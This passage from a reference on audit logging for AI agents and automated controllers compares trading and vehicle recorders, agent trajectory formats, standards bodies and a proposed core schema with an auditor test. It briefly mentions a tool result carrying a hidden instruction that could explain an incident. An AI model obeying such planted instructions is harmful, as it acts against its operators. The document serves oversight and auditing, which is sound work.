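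The project took much longer than planned. The first contractor lost the work in 2019, and brokers didn't start reporting until 2020. By 2024, the system received hundreds of billions of records on a typical day and cost more than $200 million a year to run, several times the 2016 estimates.

Brokers and exchanges have also disputed who should pay. In 2023, the SEC approved a plan that let exchanges pass their share of the cost on to brokers. A federal appeals court struck this down in July 2025, finding that the SEC had not justified the change or updated its economic analysis. Critics also objected to a government-supervised database of millions of private investors' trades. In February 2025, the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of most individual US customers. These customers' transactions stayed in the database under coded identifiers, so regulators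 could still follow an order without immediately knowing whose it was.

### Recorders in vehicles

Most new cars contain an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data when the car crashes. US rules do not require one, but any recorder a manufacturer installs must store a prescribed set of data, including the car's speed, brake use, whether the driver wore a seat belt and when the airbags inflated. The manufacturer must also make sure that a tool for reading the recorder is commercially available.

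For years, US rules required five seconds of data from before a crash, with two readings a second. In December 2024, the US road safety regulator decided to extend this to 20 seconds with ten readings a second, raising the number of readings from about 10 to about 200. Investigators wanted to know what the driver had done earlier, such as whether they had braked before reaching a junction.

In the EU, new car models have needed an event data recorder since July 2022, and all new cars have needed one since July 2024. The recorder may not store anything that identifies the car or its owner. This makes the data less useful for tracking people, but an investigator has to establish separately which car it came from.

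#### A log of who was driving

Automated driving raised a question that a crash recorder was not designed to answer: was the person or the system in control? UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. It requires an additional recorder with a short list of events:

- the system's activation and deactivation
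- a request for the driver to take over
- an emergency manoeuvre
- a detected collision
- a serious failure

Each entry contains the event, its reason where relevant, the date, and the time to within one second. The recorder must also identify the software version. If several events share a timestamp, the log must still show their order. An entry for a deactivation distinguishes between the driver pressing the off button and turning the steering wheel.

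The memory must hold at least 2,500 entries, which the regulation treats as about six months of normal use. The log can be this small because it omits camera images and the system's plans. An investigator can use it to determine, for example, that the system issued a takeover request four seconds before a crash, but not why the system failed to detect the obstacle.

### Why field-level agreement was possible there

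Trading and vehicle regulators only had to describe a few kinds of event. Traders submit, change, cancel and execute orders, and a crash recorder only has to record the moments around a collision. A general-purpose agent can take many more kinds of action, from writing software to sending email, so an equally precise list of them would never be finished.

Both regulators also had a specific use for the data. One needed to reconstruct trades to detect manipulation, and the other needed to explain crashes and establish who was driving. Each can therefore judge whether a field is worth recording. The three purposes in Article 12 are too general to guide that judgment, since almost any fact about a system could help somebody monitor it.

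The regulators could enforce their choices because companies need their permission to operate. An exchange can lose its licence, and a manufacturer cannot sell a car model in the EU without approval. Trading also already had shared codes for securities and companies, while AI agents have no generally accepted identifiers. As the history of CAT shows, people can agree on fields and still argue for years over money and privacy.

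The AI Act can make logging compulsory, but it covers too many uses for one detailed list of fields. The one exception is biometric identification, which fits the same pattern as trading and vehicles. It is a narrow task with a clear sequence, in which a system compares an image with a database and reports a match, and a person then checks it. Payments by agents are similarly narrow, so a regulator could probably agree on fields for refunds long before it could for everything an agent does.

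Two California bills from 2025 mainly concerned who checks AI systems. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors with rules for their conduct, and SB 813 proposed a role for private bodies in certifying AI systems. Under either bill, a qualified auditor would still depend on whatever the operator had chosen to log.

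## Whether to adopt one schema, and what it could contain

Trading and vehicle regulators agreed on fields for a few kinds of event. For agents and controllers in general, regulators and standards bodies have three serious options: adopt one schema soon, let several formats continue and require conversion between them, or prescribe what an auditor must be able to find out without dictating the fields.

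### Adopting one schema soon

The best argument for adopting a schema soon is that a converter can rename fields later but cannot recover data that the software never recorded, such as the time of each action. Investigators of the July attack on Hugging Face had to estimate missing times, and more archives will have the same gap the longer operators log agents without recording them.

A common schema could also combine the logs that models, rule engines and monitoring tools keep separately. Solozobov calls this separation the Fragmented Trace Problem. Without a common schema, two companies could follow the AI Act in good faith and still produce logs that an auditor cannot compare.

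Early adoption also requires less rework, because fewer companies have built dashboards and archives around their own field names. But moving too fast risks locking in a schema that is still changing. OpenTelemetry has retired some of its field names, and if a regulation had made them compulsory, operators would still have to use them.

The existing candidates also suit only some systems. Sharif defines an agent as software that uses a language model, so Agent Audit Trail excludes the cooling controller. Solozobov accepts that logging alone cannot fill the Decision Event Schema's fields for context and logic when a neural network makes the decision, because a network has no stored list of the rules it applied or the alternatives it considered. For these systems, the schema can mainly record what they had permission to do. In the refund case, the record would include the €100 limit but not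 the reason the agent paid for two lamps.

### Keeping several formats and converting between them

Kirgis and colleagues think the current variety of tools and formats is valuable in the short run because it helps the field avoid settling too early on an inferior approach. They also call interoperability between formats crucial for reliable and reproducible log analysis. Their advice concerns evaluations, which researchers can usually repeat if a log is missing something. Variety is a bigger problem after a real incident, when the auditor has only the records that exist.

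Converting existing data to a shared schema can take little effort. *Agent Data Protocol* (Song, Ramaneti and colleagues, 2025) translated 13 public datasets for training agents into one format, producing 1.3 million trajectories. In this format, actions (tool calls, code or messages) alternate with observations (text or web pages).

The 13 converters took 4,892 lines of code in total. A further script for each harness, to turn the common format into that harness's training data, averaged 77 lines. If direct conversion takes as much code per harness as conversion to the common format, the totals for A harnesses are

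without a common format: 4,892 × A
with a common format: 4,892 + 77 × A

For the three harnesses in the study, this is 14,676 lines compared with about 5,120. For 100 harnesses, Song and colleagues calculate 489,200 lines compared with 12,592, though they extrapolate from only three scripts.

Models trained on the combined data scored about 20 percentage points higher on average than the same models without it. Most of that gain comes from having relevant training data rather than from combining datasets. On a programming benchmark, one large model scored 40.3% with the combined data and 40.2% with a single well-matched dataset. A smaller model benefited more from the combined data, scoring 20.2% instead of 15.2%.

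The scores also do not measure what an auditor would lose in conversion. The format has no standard field for the time of an action, the agent's version or its permissions, so these can only go into free-form metadata. Its quality checks expect at least 80% of tool calls to have an explanation in English. This is reasonable for training data, but an auditor also needs the calls without explanations.

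#### An importer that refuses some files

Transluce's *Harbor* documents an importer that brings ATIF files into Docent, the tool that Kirgis and colleagues used to analyse their airline logs. The importer stops with an error if a file contains images, continues in another file, refers to a sub-agent or has a malformed sequence of steps. This is better for auditing than a converter that guesses, because the error shows that something is missing.

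The refusals still affect which runs an auditor can study. If the refund agent passes a payment to a separate payments agent, its trajectory may contain a sub-agent reference that the importer rejects. An error rate calculated from the imported runs would then leave out the runs with the most handoffs. The auditor should report how many files the importer rejected and read some of them by hand.

#### Why Letta made another format

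Letta's *Trajectory* (2026) presents a format for agents that learn from past sessions, including sessions in other companies' harnesses. Letta chose not to use ATIF because ATIF keeps the detail needed for replay and benchmarking, and an agent that reads old sessions has to process every token. Letta compared the formats on samples of real programming sessions:

| Format | Tokens, Claude Code sessions | Tokens, Codex sessions |
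|---|---|---|
| Original files | 951,115 | 3,919,385 |
| ATIF | 835,187 | 2,371,530 |
| Letta, with complete tool results | 211,923 | 1,938,450 |
| Letta, default settings | 170,934 | 727,516 |

For Codex, Letta removed 1.2 million tokens, or 62% of what remained after the other reductions, by shortening long tool results. An agent looking for general lessons may not need that text, but it could include a web page whose hidden instruction explains an incident. Letta also drops encrypted reasoning, which a provider might otherwise have decrypted for an auditor.

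Letta has good reasons for these choices, and no single format would suit both an investigator and a reader who wants a compact log. An operator can serve both by keeping the original log and converting a copy. The danger is that a company will treat the smaller, more convenient copy as its archive.

#### A format for translated records

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format designed for logs translated from several vendors' formats. It has five kinds of entry: messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events. A converter can keep any original field that has no equivalent, and the record can include the name and version of the software that produced it. An auditor can use that information to find the files affected by a bug in a converter.

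The draft also shows how hard it is to turn agreed requirements into fields. Birkholz and colleagues compared 11 legal and audit frameworks and derived 11 requirements common to all or most of them, including recording times and who acted. Yet the draft makes the time optional in every entry. It also describes numeric times as seconds in one place and milliseconds in another. The number 1780567205 means 10:00:05 UTC on 4 June 2026 if read as seconds, but falls on 21 January 1970 if read as milliseconds.

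An auditor would notice a refund dated 1970, but could easily miss that RLDS and ATIF use "observation" in different senses. Anyone who requires conversion therefore has to require tests that the converted data keeps its meaning, as well as checks that the files are valid.

### Prescribing what an auditor must be able to do

A regulator could instead require that an auditor be able to determine the amount, recipient and approval of every refund. This rule would still make sense if the model, harness or field names changed. For a cooling plant, the regulator might require that an auditor be able to recalculate any fan speed from the stored readings and policy.

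Such a rule also covers failures that field lists miss. If several agents share one credential, their log could have the "agent" field filled in every time and still break a rule that each agent be identifiable. Operators would also have more freedom to protect privacy, such as by keeping approvals in a separate system with restricted access.

The main weakness is enforcement. If the operator decides whether its own logs are sufficient, the auditor may discover that they aren't only after an incident. This problem is worse under Article 12 of the AI Act because its purposes are broader than that of the refund rule above. Auditors would also have to learn a new format for each client and charge for the time.

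A regulator could combine these options by prescribing the questions that logs must answer, accepting any format that records the answers, and requiring a few common fields where formats already agree. This combination fits the evidence best, because converting a record to another format cannot supply a missing approval, and a complete schema would standardize many details that engineers are still changing. How many fields can be common depends on how closely the records of controllers and agents correspond.

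### What counts as a step

Agent formats already differ in how they count the steps in a run, and controllers add a difference in what triggers a step. The cooling controller takes a step every five minutes, or 288 a day, even if it changes no settings, while an agent acts only when a customer writes or a tool replies.

Parallel work causes a more serious problem. Kirgis and colleagues note that an agent's execution can include sub-agents and concurrent branches. Suppose the customer in the refund case had sent only a photo of the damage, and the agent had started two sub-agents at once:

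| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:05:02 | The agent asks A to examine the photo and B to look up the order |
| 14:05:06 | B reports two lamps, €64 in total |
| 14:05:12 | The agent refunds €64 |
| 14:05:15 | A reports that one lamp is broken |

A log sorted by start time lists A, B and then the refund, so a reader could easily conclude that the agent knew about the single broken lamp and ignored it. In fact, the agent paid the refund without waiting for A, so the shop needs to make it wait rather than give it clearer refund rules.

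In Agent Audit Trail, each record points to the previous one in the session, so parallel branches are recorded as a single sequence. OpenTelemetry's tree would show that the same agent started all three operations. Its end times would show if A finished too late, but if A finished in time, they would not show whether the harness failed to pass on the report.

The record of an action should therefore list the earlier records the system had received when it chose that action. The Decision Event Schema comes close, since it allows several earlier decisions to feed into a later one. With such lists, a common schema can use events as its basic unit and treat "step" as a label that groups them. The cooling controller would have one group every five minutes, and an agent would have one for each model call.

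### The cooling and refund records in one schema

The two invented records from the start of this reference can be put under the same field names, but a reader who knows only those names could still misunderstand them:

| Shared field | Cooling controller | Refund agent | Difference that the name hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Plant 7, 4 June | Chat 5512 | Engineers chose the day as a unit; the chat has its own end |
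| Time | 14:05:00 | 14:05:12 | Start of a fixed interval; moment of a request |
| Version | Policy retrained on 3 June | Model M-2, harness 1.8 | The operator has the policy's weights; a provider may change M-2 without renaming it |
| Observed | 50 sensor readings | An order and a complaint | Numbers with units; text that needs interpretation |
| Rule in force | Safety limits in the plant's software | "Refund damaged goods; ask a manager above €100" | Software enforces the limits; the model has to understand the instruction |
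| Requested | Fan to 80% | Refund of €64 | A setting that lasts; a payment that happens once |
| Carried out | Fan to 75% | Refund of €64 | Same as above |
| Result | Water at 27.9 °C | "Accepted" | A measured effect with several causes; a reply from another program |
| Action probability | 0.95 | None | Policy's own figure; no equivalent for a whole tool call |
| Reward | −24 | None | A score at every step; usually no score |
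| Explanation | 25 forecasts for each candidate | Reasoning trace | Numbers used in the choice; text that may omit an influence |

Identifiers, times and versions mean mostly the same thing in both logs, but the action fields are less alike than they appear. Setting a fan to 75% is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect, so if a network fault makes the plant's software send the command twice, the second command changes nothing. If the harness sends "refund €64" twice, however, the customer may receive €128. A program that removes apparent duplicates would therefore be harmless in the plant's log but could hide an overpayment in the harness's log.

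Filling in blank fields can mislead just as much. If a converter writes a reward of 0 for the refund because the field must contain a number, the average reward over the two records becomes a meaningless −12, and the refund appears to have outperformed the fan setting. A missing action probability is worse, because a converter that enters 1 would present the overpayment as certain, although the agent overpaid in only 30 of 100 runs in the invented repeat test described earlier.

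A single "explanation" field would also encourage false comparisons between the two systems. The controller used the forecasts in its calculation, but an auditor would have to test whether the refund agent's trace influenced the payment. An auditor who counted the decisions with explanations would probably find that both systems had explained every decision, but would not learn whether the explanations were sound.

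### Standards bodies and their overlapping work

Four bodies could shape a common schema, but none has finished one. The US standards agency NIST began work on standards for agents in February. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes voluntary guidelines, support for industry-led standards, and research on agent identity and authentication, but does not name a logging schema. Logging was among the topics of a related public consultation that closed on 9 March, according to the law firm Pillsbury. NIST's work on identity may prove as useful to auditors as a list of log fields.

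| Body | Relevant work | State | Common fields for audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging | Final draft in September 2026 | An example model only |
| IETF | Individual drafts on agent records | No working group on audit records | Several competing proposals |
| OpenTelemetry | Conventions for generative AI | Still in development, with no sign of a stable release | Fields for monitoring; no standard field for approvals |
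| NIST | AI Agent Standards Initiative | Begun in February 2026 | None named |

The work overlaps but doesn't quite fit together. Kühlewind and Birkholz divide audit records into four types: interactions with users, actions, delegation, and changes in authorisation. Each type still needs a full specification. They prefer the conversation format by Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, whose February version expired on 29 August. They also leave open how their shared identifiers would relate to OpenTelemetry's, although a company is unlikely to want two identifiers for every request.

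The IETF has agreed more readily that agents need standards than on what those standards should cover. After declining the request for a meeting on audit records, it held a session on 23 July about how agents communicate. Forkast, a news site, reported that participants voted 154 to 51 for a working group but 124 to 38 against its proposed scope. The IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) present these counts as a non-binding show of hands. Hayes reports in *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support* that the IETF declined the same week to charter a group on how agents find each other.

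Both sessions matter to auditors, though neither was about logs, because agents could pass audit identifiers along with their messages. If the communication standard has no place for the identifiers, each company will have to add them in its own way.

### Vendors' incentives and who would pay

Companies that sell monitoring tools have mixed incentives to adopt a shared format. It saves them from writing a separate connection for every agent framework, but it also makes it easier for customers to move to a competitor. Rivals can cooperate when the savings are large enough, as they did on OpenTelemetry. Smaller companies have more to gain, since a customer can try their tools without changing how its agents write logs.

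Operators get fewer direct benefits from audit fields than from durations and token counts, which engineers use every day. A clear record of a missing approval mainly helps somebody who wants to show that the operator broke a rule. Kirgis and colleagues argue similarly that evaluators bear the burden of log analysis and face too little accountability for skipping it. If adoption remains voluntary, the fields that engineers already use will probably improve fastest.

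Somebody also has to pay to write converters and to update them whenever a format changes. Public money could cover some of this. The UK's AISI already develops Inspect, and NIST reports that the US National Science Foundation funds the development and security of open-source agent protocols. Song and colleagues had a grant from Fujitsu, and outside contributors wrote some of their converters. A research project can fund a few thousand lines of code, but a regulator that depends on converters needs someone with a lasting duty to maintain them.

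It makes sense for operators to pay for the logs themselves, because they choose the system and benefit from its use. A law or a customer's contract could require them to. Neither needs a central database like the US Consolidated Audit Trail, so the largest costs of that project would not arise. Small operators would still need free software that writes the common fields, or the requirement would favour companies with large engineering teams.

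### A small core with two extensions

The core schema below combines elements of the formats compared in earlier sections. It is an illustration, not an existing standard, and no operator has tested it.

| Core field | Content | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Record, run and sequence number | Where the entry belongs; the recorder numbers entries as it writes them | Decision Event Schema |
| Kind of event | Observation, action, result, approval, handoff, start, stop or gap | Agent Audit Trail |
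| Start, end and clock error | Both times, and how wrong the clock could be | Inspect; securities trading |
| Actor and versions | A separate identity for each running copy, and the version of each part | Securities trading |
| Authority | On whose behalf the system acted, the rule in force and any approval | Draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz |
| Inputs used | The earlier records that the system had when it acted | Decision Event Schema |
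| Action requested and carried out | Both versions, and whether repeating the action has a further effect | Inspect, for the two versions |
| Result and its source | What happened, who reported it and when | Agent Audit Trail, for the outcome |
| Content status | Complete, shortened, withheld, deleted, not recorded or not applicable | Decision Event Schema's levels of detail |
| Recorder | The component that wrote the entry, and any converter with its version | Draft by Birkholz, Heldt and Steele |

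Each field has its own content status, which keeps a blank reward from becoming a zero and lets an auditor tell a missing reasoning trace from one the provider withheld. An operator could mark most fields "not recorded" and still produce a valid file, but a customer or regulator could see the gaps before anything went wrong.

The extensions hold what the two kinds of system do not share:

| Purpose | Controller extension | Agent extension |
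|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Readings with units, corrections and calibration dates | The full model input, including instructions, memories and tool definitions |
| Choice | Action probability before and after any safety filter; forecasts | Reasoning trace and its form; model settings |
| Score | Each reward term and its weight | Grader, rubric and score, if the run was a test |
| End of a run | Natural end, cut-off or takeover by a person | Final answer, limit reached, crash or interruption |
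| Replay | Input normalisation, random state and the policy's memory | Recorded tool results and, where available, random state |

With the core fields, the refund from the beginning of this reference might look like this:

```json
{
  "record": "5512-4", "run": "chat-5512", "sequence": 4,
  "event": "action",
  "start": "2026-06-04T14:05:12Z",
  "end": "2026-06-04T14:05:13Z",
  "clock_error_ms": 50,
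  "actor": "refund-agent-17",
  "versions": {"model": "M-2", "harness": "1.8"},
  "authority": {"for": "shop", "rule": "refunds-6",
                "approval": "not applicable"},
  "inputs_used": ["5512-1", "5512-3"],
  "requested": {"refund_eur": 64, "order": 8841},
  "carried_out": {"refund_eur": 64, "order": 8841},
  "repeat_has_effect": true,
  "result": {"reply": "accepted", "source": "payment service",
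             "time": "2026-06-04T14:05:13Z"},
  "content_status": {"requested": "complete", "result": "complete"},
  "recorder": {"component": "harness", "converter": "none"}
}
```

Record 5512-1 is the customer's complaint about one broken lamp, and record 5512-3 is the order for two lamps. The auditor can go straight from the payment to the information behind it, but still has to compare the payment with that information.

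An extension must not change the meaning of a core field, and whoever writes it should publish definitions and examples. Otherwise, two companies could both claim to use the schema while keeping everything important in private extensions. The core can also refer to sensitive content stored elsewhere, so operators do not have to copy every customer's message into every audit file.

### Testing the schema with auditors

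A fair test would be whether independent auditors can answer a fixed list of questions using only the logs and the field definitions, with no help from the system's engineers. An outside body would stage the runs so that it knows exactly what happened, and would plant problems in some of them.

| Question | Planted problem in the cooling plant | Planted problem in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| What had the system observed? | A sensor reads two degrees too low | The photo report arrives after the payment |
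| What did it request, and what happened? | A safety check changes the fan speed | The harness retries a refund after a timeout |
| Who authorised it? | An operator takes over without a recorded reason | A manager never answers the request for consent |
| Which version acted? | Engineers replace the policy at noon | A harness update changes the refund tool |
| What followed? | A change in the weather cools the water | The bank later returns an accepted payment |
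| Are any actions missing? | The log omits an hour of commands | One refund goes through an unlogged program |

Auditors could answer "cannot tell", and the organisers would count this as correct if the records did not contain enough information to answer the question. The question about missing actions needs this option, because an operator's log may look complete when it is not. The organisers would then provide the payment company's receipts or the building software's command list and ask again. Comparing the two sets of answers would show how much the outside record contributes.

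Each auditor would receive one of four versions of a run: the original log, a converted log, the core alone, or the core with its extension. If auditors do as well with converted logs as with the core and extension, conversion may be enough. If they mainly get questions about authorisation wrong, because the original logs don't record approvals, regulators should make approval fields compulsory. If auditors are no more accurate or faster with the new schema than with the original logs, there is little reason to adopt it.

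For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 90% correct, the organisers would need about 200 independent answers for each version. Answers about the same run, or from the same auditor, are not fully independent, so the real number would be higher. The organisers should also measure how long each auditor takes, since a correct answer after three days of writing conversion scripts is much less useful than one after an hour.

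Companies could tailor their logs to the published questions, so the organisers should keep the planted problems secret and replace them between rounds.
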